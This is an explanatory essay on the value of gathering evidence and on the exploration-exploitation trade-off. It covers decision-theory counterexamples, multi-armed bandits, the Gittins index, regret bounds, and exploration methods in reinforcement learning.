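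Someone now offers the agent two bets. ODD costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN does the same for even numbers. The agent may buy either or neither, and it may glance at the clock first. If it doesn't glance, each bet has an expected payout of 50 cents, so it buys neither and loses nothing. If it glances while the hand is at 53, two of the three positions it still considers possible are even. EVEN now has an expected payout of 67 cents, so the agent buys it and loses 60 cents. It makes the same loss wherever the hand is, because an odd position always has two even neighbours and an even position has two odd ones. An agent that understands the set-up knows in advance that glancing will cost it 60 cents.

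The proof doesn't apply because the possible results overlap, so they don't form a partition. For example, the agent might learn that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53, or that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and both are true if the hand is at 52 or 53.

An obvious reply is that the agent should conclude that the hand is at 53 and buy ODD, because the glance leaves exactly 52, 53 and 54 open only when the hand is at 53. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has defended a general rule of this kind, which is to condition on the fact that one received the evidence and not just on the evidence. Another of Pettigrew's examples makes the rule seem sensible. A detective wants to know which of three executives committed a fraud, and can question the chief executive's loyal assistant. The assistant will name either of the other two if that person is guilty, but if the chief executive is guilty, the assistant will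 say only that it was one of the other two. A detective who takes this vague answer at face value will be misled, but one who knows about the loyalty and conditions on having heard the vague answer will know that it was the chief executive. As Pettigrew notes, an agent that can always follow Schoenfield's rule never expects to do worse by gathering free evidence, even if some of the evidence is false.

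Ahmed and Salow doubt that the agent at the clock can follow it, because they find it implausible that anyone could read an unmarked clock so exactly at a glance. On their description, the agent learns that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, but does not learn that this is what it has learned. They accept that philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, but they argue that "look before you leap, if looking is free" was supposed to be a platitude, so it should not depend on a disputed theory of perception.

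Ahmed and Salow also consider whether an agent can act on evidence that it doesn't know it has. They answer with an ancient example of a dog that follows its quarry to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, smells nothing and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally, although it presumably has no beliefs about its beliefs. A more awkward objection is that a glance would probably favour the middle of the range. If the agent put 80% on the true position and 10% on each neighbour, it would buy the right bet. It would go wrong, for suitably priced bets, only if it put more than 25% on each neighbour. Ahmed and Salow reply that nothing rules this out, and one can imagine someone whose guesses at the position are right only one time in three.

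Suppose that a robot instead reads the clock with an ordinary noisy sensor. The sensor reports the true position a third of the time and each neighbouring position a third of the time, and the robot knows this. A report of 53 leaves 52, 53 and 54 equally likely, just as the glance did. The robot buys EVEN, but it now wins two times in three and makes about 7 cents on average. So the glance does harm because the range it leaves open is always centred on the truth and the agent cannot use this fact, not merely because it is imprecise. A machine that stores its sensor readings and has an accurate model of how its sensors produce them is in the robot's position. The counterexample is a greater threat to people, and to any machine that cannot inspect its own evidence.

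Even in the clock example, whether looking harms the agent depends on the bet. Pettigrew points out that the agent should look if it is betting on which half of the dial the hand is in. He thinks the agent should condition on what it sees in the usual way, but not look when the bet is on odd or even.

### Risk and imprecise probabilities

The premise about expected utility can also be disputed. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices about a lottery with 100 tickets. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on the last one. The second is between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. No one who maximises expected utility could strictly prefer both, because the choices differ only in whether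 89 of the tickets pay $1 million or nothing, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, for free, whether the winning ticket is one of the 89. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both choices become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If they would then take the million, they in effect end up with the option they rejected in the second choice, and if they would gamble, with the one they rejected in the first. So in one of the two choices, they would prefer not to find out.

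Defenders of expected utility take this as evidence against the preferences, since a bookmaker could charge such a person a dollar to withhold the information. Ahmed and Salow claim only that the preferences are not obviously irrational. Inconclusive evidence can move an agent's beliefs away from the truth, and that possibility may matter more to someone who dislikes risk than it does in Good's calculation.

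Bradley and Steele's counterexample concerns agents that have no single probability for some events. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average and the agent should take it.

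Suppose the agent can learn which urn the coin flip selected before deciding whether to bet. For all it knows, that urn might contain only black marbles, only white ones or any mixture. If it refuses to choose a single probability for black, then once it knows the urn, the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bet could be worth anywhere between −1 and 3. Statisticians call this widening dilation. If the agent judges every option by its worst case, it will then turn down the bet and get 0. Without that knowledge, it would have taken the bet and expected 1. It will therefore pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

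An agent with precise probabilities has no such difficulty. If it thinks each urn is as likely to be mostly black as mostly white, learning which urn it is leaves the probability of black at one half, so the agent bets as before. This could be a reason to insist on precise probabilities, but Bradley and Steele think it is reasonable to have imprecise ones and blame the worst-case rule instead. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every probability the agent takes seriously favours some alternative. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows it. The result is modest, and it still seems odd to allow such payments.

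### Keeping to a plan

Observation can hurt an agent that acts on its latest beliefs, because the agent isn't free to ignore what it has seen. Once the agent at the clock has glanced, EVEN looks like a good bet, so it buys it. The lottery and the urns cause trouble for the same reason. Savage thought it almost obvious that observation cannot hurt, but he assumed that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler).

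This suggests a way to repair the theorem. Ahmed and Salow replace it with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, even if it never learns the answer. For example, it might program a computer to bet one way if a coin is made of silver and another way if it isn't. Choosing among all such arrangements cannot be worse than choosing a single action, because the arrangements include doing the same thing whatever the answer is. An agent can often set up the best arrangement by looking before it decides, but it can't in the clock example.

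Ye goes further in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, arguing that more free evidence is never worse than less for an agent that is sure to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. In the clock example, one such plan is to buy nothing, whatever the agent sees. An agent that follows this plan can safely look, although it must pass up a bet that then seems favourable. People find this hard, but a designer can build an agent that chooses a whole policy at the start and keeps to it.

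### When to stop looking

An agent usually has to give something up to get information, and the net value of the information is its value minus that loss. Suppose that in the weather example the agent gives up 0.5 to look out of the window, which shows only whether it is raining, or 1.5 to get a detailed forecast, which gives the weather exactly. The look has a net value of 1.33 − 0.5 = 0.83 and the forecast 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the look is the better choice even though it is less informative. In exploration, the agent gives up immediate reward.

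Under Pettigrew's rule, an agent should stop gathering information when another action, such as making a sandwich, has higher expected utility, even if the agent is still quite uncertain. For example, an agent that has looked out of the window and seen rain will stay in, so a detailed forecast is worth nothing to it. If it has seen no rain, the forecast is worth 1, because it would keep the agent indoors when it is windy and so raise its expected utility from 10 to 11. If getting the forecast would lower its utility by 1.5, the agent should stop in either case. An agent that also values accurate beliefs for their own sake has less reason to stop, because until it is certain, there is nearly always more information that it expects would make its beliefs more accurate.

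A second look at the same thing is usually worth less than the first. Someone who has pulled on a locked door can be almost sure it will not open on the next pull either. But Pettigrew notes that another pull may be rational if it takes almost no effort and a burglary would be very expensive. Checking again may also be rational because memory fades. Someone who packed a bottle of hot sauce three days ago may have been 99% sure of it then and only 90% sure now.

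An agent can make a mistake by judging each look separately. Suppose it receives a payoff of 1 for correctly guessing whether two hidden coins match. Its chance of being right is one half, which doesn't change after seeing one coin but rises to certainty after seeing both. If each look reduces the payoff by 0.1, an agent that considers only the next look will never start and expects 0.5, while one that plans both looks expects 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Pettigrew compares an inquiry to a course of dental treatment, which can be worth starting even though some visits make things worse.

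Skyrms describes the opposite mistake. Suppose more free information is always available and the agent can always postpone its decision. Good's theorem then seems to imply that the agent should look once more every time, but an agent that did this would never act. The theorem compares deciding now with looking and then deciding, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps looking and never decides. The agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for looking, including the chance that the strategy never ends in a decision.

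Thinking can also get in the way of other tasks. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman about a glazier who is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building in order to bid for a contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. She already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she has excellent evidence about which way Park Avenue runs, but she has good reason not to work it out because she might lose count.

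All of these calculations use the agent's present beliefs, including any its designer built in. If the agent in the weather example starts out 90% sure of sun and splits the rest equally between wind and rain, it plans to go out. Learning whether it is raining is then worth only 0.05 × (8 − 1) = 0.35 to it, so it won't pay 0.5 to look out of the window. If the three kinds of weather are really equally likely, it will average 7 by going out without looking, when it could have averaged 8.83 by paying to look first. An agent that starts out certain of sun will value every forecast at zero.

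## The trade-off between exploration and exploitation

An agent can often find out what an action is worth only by taking it, unlike in the weather example, where looking out of the window and going outside were separate actions. A diner learns whether a new restaurant is good by eating there, and gives up a dinner at the usual place. Always going to the usual place is exploitation, and a diner who does so may never discover a better one.

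### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent picks one of several options each turn. Each option pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the reward from the option it picked. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) trace the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, which Herbert Robbins and others developed from 1952 onwards. In a clinical trial, each patient is a turn and each treatment an option. Doctors want to find the better treatment and to cure the patients in the trial, but they cannot compare the treatments without giving some patients the worse one.

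Robbins judged a policy by its regret, the reward it loses by comparison with an agent that knew the best option from the start. If option i pays 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and p* is the highest of these probabilities, then over T turns

regret = T × p* − expected total reward = Σᵢ nᵢ (p* − pᵢ)

where nᵢ is the expected number of times the agent picks option i. Picking at random forever makes regret grow in proportion to T. So does trying each option once and then keeping to whichever did best, because there is a fixed chance of keeping to the wrong one.

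### An example with two options

Suppose one option always pays 0.6. The other pays 1 on success and 0 on failure, and the agent thinks every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Goldberg (2017), in *Multi-arm bandits*, shows that after w successes and l failures, the probability that the next try succeeds is (w + 1) / (w + l + 2). This probability is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

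An agent that considered only the next turn would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and never try the unknown option. But trying it can also improve later choices, so the agent has to work backwards from the last turn.

With three turns left, suppose the agent tries the unknown option first.

- If the try succeeds, the success probability rises to 2/3, with two turns left. A second try is worth 0.667 in itself. If it succeeds too, the probability rises to 3/4 and the agent tries again on the last turn. If it fails, the probability drops to 1/2 and the agent takes the 0.6. The two turns are worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367, which beats the 1.2 from taking the known option twice.
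- If the first try fails, the success probability drops to 1/3. Even a success on the next turn would bring it back only to 1/2, so the agent takes the known option twice and gets 1.2.

The first try is worth 0.5, so this plan yields 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783. Taking the known option three times yields 1.8, so the agent should not explore.

With four turns left, the agent has three turns after its first try. If the first try succeeds, the agent tries again, for an expected 0.667. If the second try also succeeds, the last two turns are worth 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5, and if it fails, the agent goes back to the known option for 1.2. The three turns after a successful first try are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.067. If the first try fails, the agent takes the known option three times for 1.8. The plan now yields 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433, against 2.4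 for the known option, so the agent should explore.

| Turns left | Reward given up on the first try | Expected gain on later turns | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.083 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.087 |

The first try always gives up 0.1, but it can gain more when more turns remain to use a good discovery. Exploring is worthwhile with four turns left but not with three, so an agent with four turns benefits from exploring only if it does so on the first turn.

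An agent that knew the success rate would take whichever option was better and average 0.68 a turn, or 2.72 over four turns, so even the best possible policy has an expected regret of about 0.29. Part of this regret arises because the agent gives up on the unknown option after one failure, when there is still a 16% chance that it is the better one.

### The Gittins index

The backward calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. By Villar and colleagues' formula, it takes about 1.1 billion steps for three options of the unknown kind and 100 turns. The problem had a reputation for being hopeless. The mathematician Peter Whittle told a story in which someone asks a colleague what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. The colleague replies that it is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

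John Gittins and David Jones had solved an important version of this problem by 1974. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the solution as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An agent might have one uncertain option, with a fixed payment every turn as its only alternative. It should take the payment at once if the payment is high, and try the option first if it is low. The option's Gittins index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between the two. Gittins proved that an agent with many such options does best by always picking the one with the highest index.

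Each option's index depends only on that option's record, so the agent can calculate it without considering the others. This reduces the 1.1 billion steps to about 5,000, regardless of the number of options.

The result assumes that future rewards count for less by a constant factor d each turn. If d is 0.8, a reward next turn counts for 0.8 of one now, and a reward two turns away for 0.64. The future then has an effective length of 1 / (1 − d), which is 5 turns for d = 0.8 and 100 turns for d = 0.99. The index is

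G = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of turns before stopping)

A stopping rule specifies when the agent gives up on the option. For the unknown option with d = 0.8, the rule "try once and stop" gives 0.5, and "stop at the first failure" gives 0.629. The best rule gives 0.641, which is the index.

The table lists some values for an option whose success rate could at first be anything from 0 to 1. The figures for d = 0.8 come from *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) and those for d = 0.99 from Villar and colleagues.

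| Record so far | Probability that the next try succeeds | Index, d = 0.8 | Index, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.870 |
| 1 success | 0.667 | 0.760 | 0.910 |
| 1 failure | 0.333 | 0.443 | 0.701 |
| 2 failures | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.567 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.784 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.650 |

An option that always gives a reward of 0.6 has an index of 0.6, so at either discount factor the agent should begin with the unknown option. If the first try fails, an agent with the lower discount factor switches permanently to the known option, while an agent with the higher one tries the unknown option again and switches only after a second failure.

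The index also favours options that the agent knows less about. Three of the options in the table have a success probability of one half, but the untried one has the highest index. Villar and colleagues give a case where the agent should pick the option with the lower success probability. With d = 0.99, an option with one success and two failures has a success probability of 0.4 and an index of 0.673, while an option with five successes and five failures has a success probability of 0.5 and an index of 0.650.

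The theorem holds for this kind of endless, repeated choice under these conditions:

- The options are independent, so trying one teaches the agent nothing about the others.
- An option changes only when the agent tries it.
- The agent tries one option at a time.
- Future rewards lose value by the same factor each turn.

The theorem fails if the number of turns is fixed, because the time left runs down for every option, including those the agent isn't trying. A similar index that depends on the time left can still be calculated with a method based on Whittle's. Without discounting, this index for an untried option is 0.856 with 80 turns left, 0.811 with 40, and 0.5 with one, when only the immediate reward matters. Choosing the option with the highest index no longer guarantees the best result, but it usually comes close.

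Scully and Terenin argue that the index is useful well beyond the cases where it is optimal. One of their main examples is Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune machine-learning systems when each test of a setting takes a lot of time or computing power. They treat each setting as a closed box that costs something to open. Suppose an agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each before keeping one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the agent should open the second box first, and open the first only if the second is empty. This order yields 11.4 on average after opening costs, while starting with the first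 box yields 11.3.

In real tuning problems, similar settings tend to give similar results, so the boxes aren't independent and the theorem fails. Scully and Terenin's version uses what past tests have revealed about neighbouring settings, but ignores what the next test will reveal about them. It matched or beat most of its competitors in the benchmark results they report, but there is still no theory of when it works well. The index is no longer very hard to calculate in the standard cases, and *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) comes with free software for this.

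### Why regret keeps growing

The Gittins index requires a prior and a discount factor. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins asked how low an agent could keep its regret without either, whatever the success rates were. They considered only policies that do reasonably well on every problem of a given kind. Without this restriction the question would be trivial, because a policy that always picks the first option has no regret when that option is best.

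They proved that over a large number of turns T, such an agent must try each inferior option i at least about

nᵢ ≥ ln T / D(pᵢ, p*)

times. Here D measures how hard it is to mistake one success rate for the other:

D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

*Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (Reddy, Vergassola and Celani, 2016) tests two options with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8. D is then about 0.044, so in the long run every tenfold increase in the number of turns requires about 52 more tries of the worse option, which adds 5.2 to the regret. If the rates were 0.9 and 0.89, the same increase would require about 4,300 more tries and add 43 to the regret. Each try of the worse option would add a tenth as much regret, but the agent would need far more of them to tell the options apart.

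The logarithm comes from balancing the probability of wrongly abandoning an option against the loss from doing so. The probability that a better option looks worse after n tries falls roughly as e^(−nD), but the loss from abandoning it grows in proportion to T, because the agent loses the better reward on every later turn. To stop T × e^(−nD) from growing, n has to grow as ln T / D. With a fixed number of tries, the expected loss would keep growing in proportion to T, while trying the option on a fixed share of turns would waste far more turns than necessary.

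The proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) compares the original problem with a second one, in which the worse option is slightly better than the original best one. A policy that does well on every problem must pick that option nearly all the time in the second problem. But the agent can't tell the two problems apart until it has tried the option often enough to notice a difference, so it must try it that often in the first problem too.

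Regret need not grow like this if exploiting one option also reveals whether another is better. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies an agent that has two coins and knows that one wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which, so every toss of either coin is evidence about both. The agent does best by always tossing the coin it currently thinks is better, and its expected regret never exceeds 1.25, however long it plays. If the agent instead knows that one coin is fair but not whether the other is better or worse, it learns nothing from tossing the fair coin, and regret grows logarithmically again.

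### Three simpler rules

Most bandit programs use simpler rules than the Gittins index.

An epsilon-greedy agent keeps an average of the rewards from each option. On each turn it picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average. This needs no prior and almost no calculation, but the agent never stops exploring, even when the answer is obvious. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 and ε = 0.1, it keeps picking the worse option on at least 5% of turns, which adds up to a regret of about 5,000 over a million turns. The leading term of Lai and Robbins's bound for the same case is about 31. Reducing ε in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of turns so far, can bring regret down to logarithmic growth. But the designer has to choose the starting size, and a safe choice depends on the gap between the options, which the agent is still trying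 to learn.

Upper confidence bounds direct exploration towards options that the agent knows little about. The agent tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the option's average reward so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried it. Suppose that after 100 turns, one option has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another 0.4 over 10. The first scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the agent picks the second. Each further try shrinks the second option's bonus, and the agent soon goes back to the first. It never abandons an option for good, because ln t keeps rising and will eventually raise the score of any option that the agent neglects.

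This rule needs no prior either, but the formula assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each option's distribution stays the same. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the regret of two common versions grew logarithmically but stayed above the Lai-Robbins bound. More refined versions reach the bound, including one by Lai that *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) analyses. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that for normally distributed rewards and a very patient agent, the Gittins index is nearly the same as an upper confidence bound.

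Thompson sampling comes from Thompson's 1933 paper. The agent starts with a prior over each option's success rate. Each turn, it draws one possible success rate for each option from its current beliefs, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs on the result by Bayes' rule. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the probability, given what it knows, that the option is best.

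In the two-option example, the unknown option has a 40% chance of being better than 0.6, so the agent tries it 40% of the time on the first turn. After one success, that chance rises to 64%; after one failure, it falls to 16%. Exploration fades as the agent becomes surer, without a preset schedule. Reddy and colleagues describe the rule as asymptotically optimal, which in the bandit literature means that its regret matches the Lai-Robbins bound in the long run. But the rule ignores how much time is left. With one turn left, the agent would still try the unknown option 40% of the time, although it could no longer use what it learned.

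### A simulated clinical trial

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients in which the standard treatment works 30% of the time and a new one 50%. They recorded how many patients each rule cured on average and how often the trial produced statistically convincing evidence that the new treatment was better.

| Rule | Patients cured | Trials that detected the difference |
|---|---|---|
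| Equal chance of either treatment | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling (adjusted to start cautiously) | 64.9 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 80% |
| Whichever treatment looks best so far | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 36% |
| Index adjusted for the patients left | 70.7 | 28% |

Giving everyone the new treatment would have cured 74 patients. Using the Gittins rule would have cured nearly as many, 11 more than equal randomisation, but only 19 patients on average would have received the standard treatment, too few for a reliable comparison. An agent that explores only as much as its own rewards justify can learn little about the options it rejects.

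Always giving the treatment that looked best did better than Thompson sampling, and the starting beliefs probably helped. Both treatments began with an expected success rate of 50%, which was too optimistic for one of them, so early failures made the rule switch to the other. But the rule's results varied almost twice as much from one trial to the next as those of Thompson sampling, because it sometimes stayed with the worse treatment for a long time.

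According to Villar and colleagues, no actual clinical trial had used these bandit methods at the time. Part of the reason is that a trial is also supposed to help later patients, and none of the rules in the table accounted for them. If a million people will later receive the winning treatment, the choice affects far more than 148 turns, so it makes sense to explore more.

### Weighing information against regret

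An agent could also aim for information directly. Reddy and colleagues tested a policy that always picks the option expected to reveal most about which option is best. It identified the best option as fast as possible but earned low rewards, because it kept testing when it should have been exploiting. A second policy sought information about how high the best success rate was, and it reached the Lai-Robbins bound. To learn that rate accurately, an agent mostly has to try the option that seems best, so gathering information and earning rewards largely coincide. "Maximise information" is therefore poor advice unless it specifies what the information should be about.

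Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced, takes the cost of information into account. Each turn, the agent chooses its probabilities for the options so as to minimise

(expected regret on this turn)² / (expected information gain)

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, here about which option is best. In the two-option example, the known option has an expected regret of 0.68 − 0.6 = 0.08 and provides no information. The unknown option has an expected regret of 0.18 and an expected information gain of I. If the agent tries the unknown option with probability q, the ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain is (0.08 + 0.1q)² / (qI), which is lowest at q = 0.8 whatever the value of I. The agent is therefore twice as likely to explore on the first turn as it would be under Thompson sampling.

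However many options the agent has, it never needs to randomise between more than two. The algorithm in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) therefore finds the best mixture for each pair and uses the pair with the lowest ratio.

Hirling and colleagues compared the method with the exact optimum on their two coins. They first changed the measure of information to account for discounting, because the original version, like Thompson sampling, ignores how much the future matters. When every toss was equally informative about both coins, the method was optimal. With one fair coin, it was too greedy and sometimes tossed the fair coin when the optimal agent would still have tested the other. Its regret still grew at the same logarithmic rate as the optimum.

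Hirling and colleagues also tried a version that gives information more weight by dividing the regret, rather than its square, by the information. This did better on most pairs of coins but explored too much on some. The best weight depended on the coins' success rates and on how patient the agent was, and they leave open how a designer should choose it.

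## Exploring when actions have lasting effects

A bandit offers the same options after every turn, so a bad choice loses one reward and changes nothing else. Most actions in the world also change the agent's situation, which affects what it can do and learn next. A robot that leaves a room can no longer inspect the furniture there, but it can now try the other doors in the corridor.

### Twenty choices in a row

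*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent a step along the chain and the other ends the attempt. The correct action varies from state to state. If the chain requires 20 correct actions in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts, and each additional step doubles that number. An epsilon-greedy agent does no better until it first reaches the end, because no action has earned it a reward and it has no reason to prefer one over another.

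An agent does far better if it remembers what each action did and plans a route to the nearest action it hasn't tried. It repeats the choices it knows are correct until it reaches an unfamiliar state, then picks either action. If that ends the attempt, the other action must be correct, so the agent loses at most one attempt per link. It needs 11 attempts on average to reach the reward, and at most 21. With 40 links it would need at most 41 attempts, while choosing at random would take about a trillion.

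Treating each complete sequence of 20 choices as an option turns the chain back into a bandit, but a rule that tries every option once before repeating any would then need about half a million attempts on average. The rule treats the sequences as unrelated, although a failure at the third link rules out an eighth of them.

Better bandit rules don't help if the agent applies them separately in each state. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a diver who starts in the top left corner of a square grid. Each move takes the diver down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The moves towards it carry a total penalty of 0.01, and a single wrong move puts the chest out of reach for that attempt. The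 diver also has to learn which action moves it right in each cell.

Suppose the diver explores only when the next observation will be informative. In the first cell, one move reveals which action goes right. After that, going right from that cell brings a small penalty and no immediate information, so the diver stops doing it and never reaches the cells where there is more to learn. Osband and colleagues use "deep exploration" to mean choosing actions partly for what they will let the agent learn later.

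The chain is easier if the correct choice is the same in every state. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, even an epsilon-greedy agent with a neural network solved this version, because such networks tend to apply what they learn in one state to others. This tendency is a kind of built-in knowledge, and it helped because it happened to suit the chain.

### Beliefs as part of the state

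The agent with two options in the previous section decided whether to explore by planning backwards from its last turn and tracking how each result would change its beliefs. The same method works when actions have lasting effects, if the agent's "state" includes both where it is and what it believes.

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. When the agent doesn't know which such environment it is in, it can plan in a larger one, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A state of the larger process is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b gives the agent's probability for each possible environment ν. If the agent takes action a, it expects to reach s′ with probability

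P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_ν b(ν) P_ν(s′ | s, a)

and Bayes' rule then turns b into a new belief b′. With r for the reward and d for the discount factor, the value of the best policy is

V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) × [ r + d × V(s′, b′) ]

The formula has no term for exploration or curiosity. The agent values an informative action because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can do better, just as it values moving to a better place. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the best policy for the larger process also makes the best trade-off between exploration and exploitation in the original one.

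Suppose the diver already knows the way to the chest. With one attempt left, the trip is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 − 0.01 = −0.01, so the diver should stay away. With two attempts left, finding treasure would make the second trip worth 0.99, so the first is worth −0.01 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.485 and the diver should go. These values depend on the prior. A diver who starts out 99% sure of a bomb should go only if more than 100 attempts will follow the first.

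Even when actions have lasting effects, information that cannot improve a decision is worthless. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that optimal exploration therefore reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future reward.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for problems of realistic size. With two actions and two possible results of each, there are 4 possible histories after one step, 16 after two and over a trillion after 20. Some histories lead to the same beliefs, but the number of combined states still grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The Gittins index avoids this in bandits by evaluating each option separately, but an agent can't do that when one action determines whether others will be available.

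Agents can approximate the solution by repeatedly drawing a possible environment from their beliefs and simulating what would happen in it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses this method and proves that the resulting policy approaches the best one as the number of simulations grows without limit.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

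A simpler approach is optimism, which extends upper confidence bounds from single options to whole plans. The agent assumes that it is in the best environment it cannot yet rule out and follows the best policy for that environment. The diver assumes that the chest holds treasure and goes right whenever possible. If the assumption is wrong, the diver finds out by acting on it. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the first algorithm of this general sort that is guaranteed to learn in polynomial time, meaning that learning time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states.

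Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling in a similar way. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Strens. Before each attempt, the agent draws one complete model of the environment from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the attempt ends. Half of the diver's models contain treasure, so the diver heads for the chest about half the time.

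The agent has to keep the same model for the whole attempt. If the diver drew a new model before every move, the diver would assume a bomb and go left half the time. Even a diver who knew the way would then move right 20 times in a row only once in 1,048,576 attempts, which is no better than moving at random.

For a grid with 20 rows, Osband and colleagues' analysis gives roughly these learning times:

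| Method | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|
| Best possible | about 10 |
| Optimism | 20 or fewer |
| Posterior sampling | 40 or fewer |
| Mostly exploiting, with some random moves | about a million or more |
| Exploring only for immediate information | may never learn |
| Pure exploitation | may never learn |

Optimism works best here, but it ignores how likely the treasure is. An optimistic diver who was 99% sure of a bomb would still go straight for the chest, while a diver using posterior sampling would go there on about one attempt in a hundred. Optimism is especially risky where exploration can lead into traps, a danger that Leike (2016) mentions in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

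Finding the most favourable environment that fits the evidence can also take an impractical amount of computation, while posterior sampling needs only one draw. In simulations in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016), posterior sampling did much better than UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm.

Both approaches become difficult when there are too many states to list. Osband and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a random but plausible estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, instead of a complete model. For a version that lists every state, they prove that average regret over L attempts grows no faster than roughly H√(SAHL), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an attempt. Doubling both H and S multiplies this bound by four, whereas doubling the length of the chain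 squares the number of attempts an agent needs if it tries actions at random.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

The diver knows that there is a chest, but an agent may have no idea where to look for rewards. When rewards are also rare, designers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent in proportion to its prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what it then perceived. Familiar places soon become predictable and no longer produce a reward, so the agent moves on.

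In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the games' scores, yet they scored more than a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the images. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, so the curious agent collected points while seeking those patterns. It also avoided losing its last life, because that would have returned it to a very familiar starting position. In some other games, curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity worked so well partly because game designers are good at designing games that lead players onwards.

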